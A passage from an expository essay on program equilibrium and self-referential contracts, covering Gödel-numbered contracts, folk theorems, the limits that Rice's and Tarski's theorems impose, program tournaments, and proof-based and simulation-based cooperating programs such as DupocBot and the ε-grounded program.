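| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| The other firm has the expected contract, and the message is A | 9 | 10 |
| The other firm has the expected contract, and the message is B | 10 | 9 |
| The other firm has any other contract | 0 | 0 |

If a firm deviates, its rival gives its product away. Even a consumer who prefers the deviator's product would get a surplus of only 8 from buying it at a price of 1, but 8.5 from taking the free one, so the deviator earns nothing. The consumer gains nothing by lying, and each firm expects to earn 4.5. Szentes concludes that the law should prohibit contracts on contracts in markets like this, because they let competitors act as a monopolist.

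The text of firm 1's contract has to identify firm 2's, which has to identify firm 1's. Szentes solves this by giving each firm a template with two blanks, *x* and *y*. The templates are T₁ and T₂, and their Gödel numbers are *t*₁ and *t*₂. In T₁, the target is the number of the text obtained by decoding *y* and filling the blanks in the decoded text with *x* and *y*. T₂ is the same, except that *x* is decoded. Each firm's contract is its template with *t*₁ in place of *x* and *t*₂ in place of *y*. Decoding *t*₂ gives T₂, and filling its blanks with *t*₁ and *t*₂ gives firm 2's contract, so firm 1's contract identifies firm 2's. Firm 2's contract identifies firm 1's in the same way.

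No new vocabulary is necessary, but the authors have to coordinate on more than they did with K, where they only had to choose the same template. Writing firm 1's contract requires the number of firm 2's template, and therefore its exact wording. Each author therefore has to write both templates, and the two authors have to agree on which firm uses which.

### Which outcomes such contracts can sustain

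Peters and Szentes extend the method to any number of players with finitely many actions. In their game, a contract may leave its author several actions to choose from. Once everyone has submitted a contract, the players choose at the same time from the actions still open to them.

The result is a folk theorem. Player *i*'s minmax payoff, if nobody randomises, is

*v*ᵢ = min over *a*₋ᵢ of ( max over *a*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) ),

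where *a*ᵢ is player *i*'s action and *a*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's. The others choose the actions that hurt *i* most, and *i* responds as well as possible. When the players have no private information, a combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the minmax payoff is 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify, while the outcomes in which one player gets 4 and the other 0 do not. Tennenholtz had proved that such outcomes are attainable, but not that equilibria could never give a player less.

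To prove that second half, suppose an equilibrium gave player *i* less than *v*ᵢ. Player *i* could submit a contract that leaves every action open. The other contracts might then narrow the other players' choices, but *i* could still choose the best reply to whatever those players did. This would give *i* at least *v*ᵢ, so the original contracts were not an equilibrium.

For the other half, Peters and Szentes write a template for each player, with one blank for every player's template number, and fill in the blanks as in the two-firm case. Each finished contract can calculate the number every player's contract should have, and it counts the mismatches. If there are none, it chooses its player's action in the target outcome. If exactly one player, *j*, has the wrong number, it chooses the action that helps hold *j* down to *v*ⱼ. Player *j* can't gain from deviating, since the target outcome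 already gives *j* at least *v*ⱼ. The contract has to identify the deviator because an action that hurts one player may benefit another.

If two or more players have the wrong number, these contracts still play the target outcome. This is harmless in the proof, because an equilibrium only has to withstand one player changing at a time, but it can hurt players who write their contracts separately. Suppose each of three players either takes 1 or gives 2 to each of the others, so that they get 4 each if all give and 1 each if all take. Players 1 and 2 submit matching contracts, and player 3 submits the same contract in a different wording. The contracts of players 1 and 2 each detect one mismatch and take, while player 3's contract detects two and gives, so player 3 gets 0 and the others get 3 each. If all three wordings differed, every contract would detect two mismatches and give, and the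 players would get 4 each by accident. Changing the clause so that any mismatch leads to taking would keep the equilibrium and guarantee each player at least 1.

Celik and Peters study contracts with no punishments. The contracts take effect only if they all agree with one another, and otherwise everyone is free to act as they like. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lack of punishments makes no difference, since players who are free to choose defect anyway. In other games, it can rule out outcomes that depend on a threat nobody would want to carry out.

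Suppose player 1 gets 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin, and player 2 gets 1 if they choose different sides. Player 1's minmax payoff is 1. Szentes uses insertion again to show that player 2's contract cannot push player 1 below this payoff by reading player 1's contract and always choosing the opposite side, even though it can tailor its response to the exact deviation. Player 1 can submit a contract that chooses whatever side player 2's contract chooses when it reads that same contract, so the sides always match.

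The general argument works the same way. Suppose that for every response *r* by player 2's contract there were some action, *f*(*r*), that player 1 could never combine with it. Player 1 could then write a contract that takes the action *f*(*r*), where *r* is player 2's response to that contract, and this would produce the supposedly impossible combination. So there must be at least one response that player 1 can combine with any action. Player 1 can secure the best reply to that response, so the other players gain nothing by making the punishment depend on how someone deviated as well as on who did.

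### When players have private information

A contract can reveal what its author knows, and this shrinks the set of outcomes that contracts can sustain. In one of Peters and Szentes's examples, player 1 is one of two types, and a central mediator could get both players a payoff of 3 by asking player 1's type in private and then telling each player what to do. Contracts can't reproduce this because player 2 has to act differently towards each type, so player 1's contract must reveal the type. Player 2 could then submit a contract that leaves both actions open and choose after seeing player 1's. If player 1 punishes by choosing the first action with probability π, player 2's two options are worth 4 − π and 5π − 1 when player 1 is of the first type. The better option is always worth at least 19/6, or about 3.17, and the same is true for the second type. This is more than 3, so player 2 prefers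 to deviate. The loss disappears if the players' types are independent and nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's type, because learning the type then doesn't help a deviator.

These details come from the January 2009 draft. Peters and Szentes's *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, published in *Econometrica* in 2012, keeps the draft's two broad conclusions. A folk theorem holds when information is complete, and contracts support a smaller set of outcomes than a central mediator could achieve when it is incomplete. The draft describes that smaller set with inequalities that rule out imitating another type or deviating. According to Szentes, the published paper's main result is that contracts achieve exactly the outcomes a mediator could achieve if all messages were public and anyone who stayed out could condition their actions on the others' reports.

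### Finding the same contract

The folk theorem shows that matching contracts are an equilibrium, but not that two people writing their contracts separately would arrive at them. It doesn't explain how either would come to expect K from the other.

K also has infinitely many variants. Adding a clause that is always true to the template, such as "and 2 > 1" or "and 3 > 2", changes the template's number. Inserting the new number gives a contract that cooperates with its own copies and defects against K. Peters and Szentes use this trick deliberately in the draft, so that two types of the same player can submit contracts that behave identically but have different numbers. For contract writers who are trying to match, each variant is another equilibrium with the same payoffs, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

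Gödel numbering removes one source of disagreement. Once two authors have the same template and the same code, calculating *t* and inserting it is mechanical, so both get the same K without guessing a number. They still have to choose the template. The plain one has some claim to be a focal point because it has no superfluous clause, but that depends on what people notice rather than on arithmetic.

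## When the parties encode or word their commitments differently

Two authors who share a template and a code end up with the same contract. Now suppose they share the template but number the symbols differently. In the toy code, "=" is 1, "0" is 2 and "x" is 3, so the text "x = 0" has the number 600. If the second author swaps the numbers of "=" and "x", the same text becomes the sequence 1, 3, 2, and its number is

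2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 2 × 27 × 25 = 1,350.

Someone who uses the first code decodes 1,350 as "= x 0", which isn't a formula. Players who compared only these numbers would defect against each other despite having identical contracts.

### Writing the code into the contract

According to Peters and Szentes's 2009 draft, the parties need to agree only on the language they write in. The draft uses a Gödel numbering only for convenience, and any definable one-to-one rule for pairing texts with whole numbers would work. A party can also define its code in its own contract, so that a judge or an opponent who has never seen the code can calculate with it.

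Defining the code within each contract makes the contract intelligible, but it doesn't make two contracts match. Suppose contract A defines one code and contract B defines another. Each numbers the other's text by its own code and compares the result with its own number. Anyone who knows the language can work out that both will defect, because the different definitions make the texts different, so A and B have different numbers under either code.

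In Peters and Szentes's game, the rules give each contract the other's number, so one code is already public. A party who prefers a different code can convert, decoding 600 to "x = 0" and re-encoding it as 1,350, but the conversion instructions make the contract longer and different from one without them. The easiest way to match is for both parties to use the code in the rules, since each knows the other has read them.

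### Translating a copy-checker

Converting between two codes for the same texts is easy. Different programming languages are a harder case, and one can treat them as numberings too. Each program has a number *p*, and φ*ₚ* is the function that the program computes. Kavvos (2016), in *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion*, lists three conditions that make such a numbering "acceptable":

- Every function that a computer can calculate has a program, including functions that have no value for some inputs because the program runs forever.
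- The language can run its own programs. Some program takes *x* and *y* and gives the value of φ*ₓ*(*y*).
- A program can fix another program's first input. There is a procedure *S*, which always finishes, such that running program *S*(*p*, *x*) on *y* gives the same result as running *p* on *x* and *y*.

Ordinary programming languages meet these conditions if one ignores limits on memory. The logician Hartley Rogers proved that for any two acceptable numberings φ and ψ, there is a computable function *t* that translates every program *p* in φ into a program in ψ that computes the same function, so φ*ₚ* = ψ*ₜ*₍*ₚ*₎. A stronger version of the theorem gives a translation that pairs the programs of the two languages one to one.

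Every acceptable numbering also contains copy-checkers. This follows from a theorem of Stephen Kleene, which lets a program use its own number. Let *f*(*e*, *y*) be "cooperate" if *y* = *e* and "defect" otherwise. Write a program *p* that takes *x* and *y* and computes *f*(*S*(*x*, *x*), *y*), and let *e* = *S*(*p*, *p*). Then

φ*ₑ*(*y*) = φ*ₚ*(*p*, *y*) = *f*(*S*(*p*, *p*), *y*) = *f*(*e*, *y*),

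so program *e* cooperates with its own number and nothing else. This is the same trick as inserting a template's number into the template. It supports Peters and Szentes on one point, since the choice of code makes no difference to whether a self-referential contract exists.

Translation doesn't solve the problem of matching, though. Suppose *e* is a copy-checker in Python, and a mechanical translator turns it into a C++ program, *t*(*e*). The translation computes the same function, so it cooperates with the Python text *e* and defects against everything else. When the two meet, *t*(*e*) cooperates and *e* defects, because the text of *t*(*e*) differs from that of *e*. With the payoffs used here, the player who submitted the translation gets 0 and the other gets 4. Two copies of the translation would defect against each other, because each still checks for the Python text instead of its own.

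A human programmer would probably translate the intention instead and write "cooperate with copies of this program" in C++. That gives an ordinary C++ copy-checker, which is safe from exploitation but no better at matching. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a copy-checker in C++ and one in Python defect against each other.

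The parties could write two programs that name each other, as Szentes's two firms do, but each party would need the exact text of the program written in the other's language. Putting a translator inside each program raises a similar difficulty. Rogers's theorem guarantees that a translator exists, but there are infinitely many, because every program has infinitely many equivalents and a translator may produce any of them. Peters and Szentes's result therefore depends heavily on their condition that the parties share a language.

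### A language with one program for each function

A language leaves no room for different wordings if every computable function has exactly one program in it. Such a language is called a Friedberg numbering, after Richard Friedberg, who published the idea in 1958. In *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems*, Moelius (2012) proves a well-known result about these numberings. A computer can decide whether any two programs in a language compute the same function if and only if programs can be translated both ways between that language and a Friedberg numbering.

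In a Friedberg numbering, it is trivial to decide whether two programs compute the same function, because they do so only if their numbers are equal. If a translator *t* could turn any Python program into its Friedberg number, one could decide whether any two Python programs *p* and *q* behave alike by checking whether *t*(*p*) = *t*(*q*). No computer can decide this for all Python programs, as the argument after next shows, so no such translator exists. An author with a Python program in mind therefore has no general method for finding its unique number.

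Friedberg numberings also don't guarantee that a program can refer to itself. Kleene's theorem implies that for any computable way *f* of changing one program into another, some program *e* computes the same function as *f*(*e*). This fails in a Friedberg numbering when *f*(*e*) = *e* + 1, because programs *e* and *e* + 1 never compute the same function. The other two conditions hold, so *S* must be the one that fails.

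A Friedberg numbering can still include one copy-checker. The function "cooperate if the input is 0, otherwise defect" has some number *k* in any Friedberg numbering. Swapping programs 0 and *k* produces another Friedberg numbering, in which program 0 cooperates only with itself. But two strangers are very unlikely to both think of this numbering, and if they could agree on it, they could just as easily agree on a one-line Python program.

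### Ten small choices

Programmers who share a language and a code can still word a program differently. Besides the extra space and the reordered condition, Critch mentions a comment, which is a note to human readers that the computer ignores. One comment is enough to stop two copy-checkers from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the slightly different version might come from another community, where programming habits may differ.

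Suppose two authors each write a copy-checker, which involves ten independent choices between two wordings, such as testing for equality or difference, using single or double quotation marks, and ending with or without a blank line. If both authors choose at random, they match on each choice with probability 1/2 and on all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Shared wording habits make a match more likely. If each author takes the usual wording with probability *s*, they match on one choice with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)², since both can take the usual wording or both the unusual one. The chance that the whole texts match, across all ten choices, is this number to the tenth power. Each player's expected payoff is 1 plus twice that chance, as before.

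| How often each author takes the usual wording | Match on one choice | Match on all ten | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 82% | 14% | 1.27 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 37% | 1.74 |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 2.64 |

Two parties who each use the usual wording 90% of the time still fail to match about six times in seven. To have an even chance of matching, each would have to use it about 96.5% of the time.

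The match probability of 0.14 depends heavily on the assumption that the choices are independent. Suppose instead that each author has a 90% chance of following a common style guide throughout, and otherwise takes the unusual wording every time. Each choice still goes the usual way 90% of the time, but the two texts now match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A well-known example program would have the same effect, because copying it settles all ten choices at once. An author who knows that both are trying to match also has a reason to avoid personal touches.

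Another remedy is to tidy both texts before comparing them, for instance by removing comments and renaming variables in a standard way. If tidying settles seven of the ten choices, programs by authors who follow custom 90% of the time match with probability 0.82³, or about 55%. This works only if both programs tidy in the same way, since the tidying instructions are part of each program. Tidying must also preserve the program's behaviour. Deleting every space in a Python program, for example, would remove the indentation that helps determine which instructions belong together. Two programs that behave differently could then look identical, and a defector could pass for a copy.

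### Why no program can always recognise the same behaviour

The natural next step is to ignore wording and compare what the programs do. Kavvos illustrates the distinction with the planet Venus, which people have called both the morning star and the evening star. A program that checks for exact copies would treat the two names as different, but the goal is to recognize that they refer to the same planet.

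No program can carry out this check in every case. Let *q* be the program that always cooperates. For any program *M*, let *p* be the program that runs *M* for as many steps as there are characters in the opponent's text, then defects if *M* has stopped and cooperates otherwise. *p* always finishes. If *M* never stops, *p* cooperates with everybody and so behaves exactly like *q*. If *M* stops after a million steps, *p* defects against every opponent whose text has at least a million characters.

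A perfect test of whether *p* and *q* behave the same would therefore reveal whether *M* ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *M*. If one could, someone could use self-reference to write a second program that ran the first on the second's own code and then did the opposite of the result, stopping if the result was "never stops" and running forever otherwise.

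Rice's theorem generalises the result. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. Examples include "cooperates with everyone", "cooperates with at least one opponent" and "computes the same function as *q*".

Rice's theorem does not rule out tests that sometimes return "don't know". A program can easily detect that two texts differ only in a comment, and if it defects whenever the test is inconclusive, it misses some chances to cooperate but is not exploited. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists Rice's theorem and sensitivity to trivial changes of wording among the practical obstacles to program equilibrium, and proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's program. Programs can also get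 around the theorem by searching for proofs or simulating the opponent.

Even a perfect test would not be enough for copy-checkers. Each wording of the copy-checker cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two wordings give different answers to the same opponents. Filan raises this point about Oesterheld's example of the reordered condition in their interview. The two templates describe the same function while "this program" is left blank, but filling each blank with a reference to that version's own text produces two programs that behave differently.

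### Can a contract refer to the other contract's function?

In the draft, Peters and Szentes present it as an advantage that their contracts don't have to be programs. They note that a copy-checking machine defects against a machine that does the same calculation but has a different description, and that no machine can avoid this fault. They then propose a contract, which they call "obviously definable", that cooperates if *c*₂ ⇔ *c*\* and defects otherwise. Here *c*₂ is the other player's contract, *c*\* is a fixed contract, and ⇔ means that the two formulas are true in exactly the same cases. This contract would depend on the function that *c*₂ describes, not on how it is written.

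If the other player may submit any arithmetical contract, it isn't definable. This follows from Tarski's theorem, which states that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the numbers of the true statements of arithmetic. The argument is short:

1. Suppose there were a formula E(*n*) that was true exactly when contract number *n* described the same function as *c*\*.
2. Take any statement σ of arithmetic, and write the contract *c*_σ: "If σ is true, do what *c*\* does; otherwise do the opposite." This is an allowed contract, because it specifies one action against every opponent whether σ is true or false.
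3. The contract *c*_σ describes the same function as *c*\* exactly when σ is true.
4. One can calculate the number of *c*_σ from the number of σ. Putting that calculation into E gives a formula that is true exactly when σ is true, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

Tarski's theorem comes from the same insertion method that produced the self-referential contract K. Critch states the general result, the diagonal lemma, and credits it to Rudolf Carnap in 1934. For any formula F with one blank, there is a sentence that is provably equivalent to F applied to the sentence's own number. If truth were definable, F could be "is not the number of a true statement", and the resulting sentence would be true exactly when it was not true. The method that lets a contract recognise its own text therefore also prevents contracts in this language from recognising every equivalent text.

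Peters and Szentes's proposal does work if the other player must submit a program that always stops. Arithmetic can describe each run of a program, so it can express that two programs give the same output for every input. A definable contract can condition on this statement even though, by Rice's theorem, no program can always determine whether it is true. Enforcing such a contract would be strange, since a judge might have no way to learn what it required.

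With unrestricted contracts, a player can still condition on *provable* equivalence. Given a Gödel numbering, arithmetic has a formula that is true exactly when one number encodes a proof of the statement that another number encodes. A contract can therefore cooperate if a proof exists that *c*₂ ⇔ *c*\*. It would still cooperate if *c*₂ differed from *c*\* only by a reordered condition or an idle clause such as "and 2 > 1", because short proofs show that these changes make no difference. But it must miss some equivalent contracts, because provable equivalence is definable and true equivalence is not. If the axioms are true, these are its only errors. Critch's programs search only for proofs up to a fixed length, which guarantees that the search ends.

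The mistake doesn't affect the folk theorem, because the contracts in its proof compare numbers without having to determine whether two texts describe the same function. In the abstract of the 2012 version, Peters and Szentes likewise describe contracts as definable functions of the Gödel code of every other player's contract.

### What people did in program tournaments

In 2013, the online forum LessWrong hosted a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs. The rules required every program to be written in a version of Scheme. Each program played one round against every other, and the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Entrants could describe their programs' behaviour to one another beforehand, but they couldn't copy each other's code.

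During the discussion beforehand, someone suggested partial text matching, in which a program would cooperate if its first 117 characters matched the other program's and otherwise follow whatever strategy its author liked. This resembles Howard's proposal that two programs need to share only one subroutine. Another participant noticed that a program could begin with the same 117 characters and then use the rest of its text to change what they did. Howard's version needs the shared part to control the decision, and a matching prefix doesn't guarantee that.

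The tournament had 21 entries, and the top three all chose at random. Luck contributed a lot to this result. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times, the official winner came third on average, behind two programs that did read code but mostly defected. One of these was meant to cooperate with programs that simulated it properly, and its programmer had expected many more opponents of that kind. In the official run it defected in every match.

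Oesterheld told Filan he recalled several entries that searched the other program for particular words. One, which finished last, cooperated with programs that contained "quine" or contained neither "eval" nor "thread". It would therefore have cooperated with a program that did nothing but defect.

Text matching had a better chance in *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold. People submitted JavaScript programs, most of them in public, so later entrants could read earlier programs before writing their own. Each pair played between 1 and 100 games, and programs received the history of their match and the text of both programs. Of 62 submissions, 42 were valid. Universal cooperation would have given each program 84 points and universal defection 42.

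| Program | Points |
|---|---|
| The winner, which simulated its opponent | 85.5 |
| Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move | 66.2 |
| Average of all programs | 59.5 |
| Always defects | 57.0 |
| Cooperates if the other text contains "r = 1" | 55.0 |
| Cooperates with copies of itself and with any text that lacks the word "Math" | 48.0 |
| Always cooperates | 42.3 |

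A program cooperated by setting the variable *r* to 1, so "r = 1" looks like a promise to cooperate. One entrant submitted a program that cooperated as long as its opponent always had. Another program had the same rule with "1 &&" in front, meaning "1 and". This addition makes no difference to the result, but it puts the string "r = 1" into the text, so the checker cooperated with the second program and defected against the first. The checker would also have missed "r=1", written without spaces.

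The program that came fourth, with 74.9 points, set *r* to 1 and then immediately replaced that value. Its text passed the check, but it defected against the checker in every game. The program that looked for "Math" was apparently meant to avoid opponents that chose at random, since JavaScript programs usually use "Math" to get a random number. It cooperated with the simplest defectors, whose code was only "r = 0;".

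Filan, who came third, thinks that simple checks of the text can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much calculation. These two beat unconditional cooperation but scored less than unconditional defection. Neither tournament was a clean test of whether willing partners can match, because only first place counted for much, so an entrant could gain by lowering a rival's score. The LessWrong tournament also banned copying, which removed the easiest way to produce identical texts.

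Manifold also numbered the programs in order of submission and gave each program its opponent's number, so a program could identify its opponent regardless of how the code was worded. Some entrants wrote programs that cooperated only with particular numbers. Four such programs helped the winner, although its author hadn't arranged this and would have won without them. One person had noticed that entrants could bet on the result, and that it was easier to pick a good program and help it win than to write the best one. Such a number identifies a partner even if nobody else has seen its code, but it doesn't show whether that partner will cooperate.

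## Matching what a commitment does instead of how it is written

Willing partners can often cooperate despite Rice's theorem, because each program only has to establish that the other will cooperate with it in this one game, and can defect if it can't establish that. It can search for a proof or run the other program to see what it does. Either way, it can cooperate with programs whose wording its author never anticipated.

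### A program that looks for a proof

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA can describe programs and proofs once a Gödel numbering has turned them into numbers. Bárász and colleagues published the program under the name FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Oesterheld traces the idea to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev.

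DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a very short proof that the other program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because PA doesn't prove false statements. For the same reason, it cooperates only when the other program does too, so nobody can exploit it to get more than 3.

Two copies of DupocBot also cooperate with each other, though it is harder to see why. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at the first attempt. Most expected both searches to reach their limits, after which both programs would defect.

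### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *P* of arithmetic, if PA proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", then PA proves *P*.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" for every *P*, even though this only expresses trust in PA's own proofs. When *P* is "0 = 1", the conditional means that PA never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

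The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same insertion method as the self-referential contract. Insertion produces a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then *P*". The rest takes four steps:

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then PA can also prove that ψ is provable, by checking the proof line by line. Together with ψ itself, this gives a proof of *P*. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then *P* is provable".
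2. By assumption, PA proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". It therefore proves "if ψ is provable, then *P*".
3. This last statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ.
4. PA can therefore prove that ψ is provable, and by step 2 it proves *P*.

Now let *P* be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If *P* is provable, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes *P* true. PA can prove this conditional from DupocBot's instructions. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves *P*, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

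Programs can cooperate without being copies of each other. Suppose player 1 writes a version A in Python and player 2 writes a version B in C++. Let *P* be "A cooperates with B, and B cooperates with A". If *P* is provable, so is each half of it. A then finds a proof that B cooperates, B finds a proof that A cooperates, and both cooperate, so *P* is true. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of *P*, so A and B cooperate, whereas two copy-checkers in different languages would defect.

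The outcome does depend on which action the programs look for. Oesterheld tells Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the proof. CupodBot, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that the other program defects, and it cooperates if it finds none. Swapping the labels in the argument above shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. Filan explains that such programs set up a self-fulfilling prophecy, so whoever writes them should choose a good one.

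### Limiting the search

DupocBot cannot be implemented as described, because no computer can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. Two copies defect if *k* is too small for any useful proof, but they cooperate for every sufficiently large *k*.

To show this, Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two copies with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove, for all *k* at once, that *p*(*k*) is true if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The limit *f*(*k*) has to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of *k*, because even writing *k* in a proof takes about log *k* characters.

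The two authors don't have to choose the same limit. Critch considers programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other program does, and that allow extra characters for longer opponents. Critch proves that two different programs of this kind cooperate with each other if both limits are large enough. The theorem guarantees that a large enough limit exists but doesn't specify its size.

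Trying every possible proof is hopeless in practice. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 characters. Some programs are also very hard to prove anything about, and Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example. Filan and Oesterheld both read the proof-based results as a model of parties who have good reasons for their beliefs about each other. Filan isn't sure that Löb's theorem carries over to beliefs that haven't been proved.

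Proving an easier statement can also be enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, propose CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"). It tries to prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Against a copy of itself, both halves are the same statement, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC is as safe as DupocBot because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will then cooperate too.

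### A program that runs the other one

A program could also run its opponent and copy the result, but two programs that did this would call each other forever. Oesterheld's ε-grounded program, introduced in 2019, avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with the ε-grounded program as the opponent and copies the result.

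When two of these programs meet, each run has probability ε of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. The probability that the chain is still going after *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs finish with probability 1. On average, they need (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or nine if ε = 0.1. The last run in the chain cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat in a repeated game, with the immediate cooperation corresponding to the first round.

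If ε is too large, defecting against the program pays. In this game, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates and an extra 1 for defecting. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with the ε-grounded program with probability *q*. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the player can expect

3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is less than 2/3, this increases with *q*, so always cooperating is best and gives 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, every *q* gives 3. Above 2/3, always defecting gives 1 + 3ε, which is more than 3. Two ε-grounded programs are therefore in equilibrium as long as neither ε exceeds 2/3.

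The two programs can use different values of ε, and one can even use 0 as long as the other doesn't. Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded program gets 1 − ε on average, slightly less than the 1 that DupocBot would get. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts this loss to a hundredth of a point, but two such programs then need 99 simulations on average. Filan finds these repeated simulations wasteful, but Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of them.

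### Which programs cooperate with each other

Authors writing separately may also choose different constructors, which are recipes that turn a target outcome and a condition into a full commitment. One might submit DupocBot and the other an ε-grounded program. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld works out what happens for five constructors: the copy-checker, DupocBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded program and PrudentBot.

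PrudentBot, also from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoids cooperating with programs that would have cooperated anyway. DupocBot and the ε-grounded program both get 3 from a program that always cooperates, but could have got 4 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a constant defector. The second proof uses PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. PA alone can't prove that DupocBot defects against a constant defector, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates.

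Oesterheld isn't convinced that cooperating with an unconditional cooperator is a mistake. Although there is no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, a programmer might choose at random between a program that always cooperates, a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with the first, and so on up a hierarchy. A player who defected against the first program would then lose the cooperation of the others.

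Oesterheld gives PrudentBot a threshold θ. It has to prove that the other program defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ. With that change, these are the results:

| Pair | What happens |
|---|---|
| DupocBot and CIMCIC | Both cooperate |
| DupocBot and PrudentBot | Both cooperate |
| CIMCIC and PrudentBot | Both cooperate |
| DupocBot and the ε-grounded program | Both cooperate |
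| CIMCIC and the ε-grounded program | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program | Both cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε; otherwise PrudentBot defects |
| The copy-checker and DupocBot, CIMCIC or PrudentBot | Both defect |
| The copy-checker and the ε-grounded program | The copy-checker defects; the other cooperates with probability ε |

Critch and colleagues had already shown that DupocBot cooperates with CIMCIC, and Bárász and colleagues had shown that DupocBot cooperates with PrudentBot. Oesterheld adds the other cooperating pairs. Every cooperating pair is also an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3.

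The copy-checker defects against all the other programs because it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. The three proof-based programs cooperate only with programs that cooperate with them, so they defect too. The ε-grounded program runs the copy-checker and copies its defection, except when it cooperates by chance.

PrudentBot can fail because the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates even with a constant defector. The program defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − ε. If θ is larger than 1 − ε, what PrudentBot needs to prove is false, so it finds no proof and defects. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot's author gets 1 + 3ε = 1.3 on average and the other author gets 1 − ε = 0.9, instead of 3 each. The original PrudentBot corresponds to θ = 1, so it fails against every ε-grounded program. The authors can avoid this without agreeing on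 exact numbers, as long as one keeps ε at or below 0.1 and the other keeps θ at or below 0.9.

### A mixed pair in full

Suppose player 1 submits DupocBot and player 2 submits the ε-grounded program. Since proofs in PA have to deal with a program that uses chance, Oesterheld treats the random choices as an endless string of 0s and 1s that the program reads. If ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates immediately when the first three digits are 0. A proof then needs only two cases, depending on whether the string starts with three 0s.

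Let *P* be "the ε-grounded program cooperates with DupocBot, whatever the random digits are".

1. If *P* is provable, DupocBot finds a proof and cooperates. This follows from DupocBot's instructions.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program cooperates in both cases. Either it cooperates immediately, or it runs DupocBot, sees it cooperate and copies it.
3. PA can prove both of these conditionals, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
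4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*.
5. DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so the ε-grounded program cooperates as well.

Each player gets 3. DupocBot never runs its opponent, so the two programs don't keep calling each other. If CIMCIC replaces DupocBot, the argument is even shorter, because step 2 is then already the statement that CIMCIC has to prove.

Oesterheld finds these results reassuring because the programs work in quite different ways. The results are weaker evidence about programs written by strangers, because all four flexible programs come from a small group of researchers trying to achieve mutual cooperation in the same game. Oesterheld also mostly ignores limits on proof length. He notes that they matter more for PrudentBot, and Critch and colleagues list this among their open problems.

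### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues show that some programs cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect, and that others do the reverse. One of their ten open problems was what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues have since shown that, for a specific proof system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever limit *k* they share. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot's author gets 4 and CupodBot's author gets 0.

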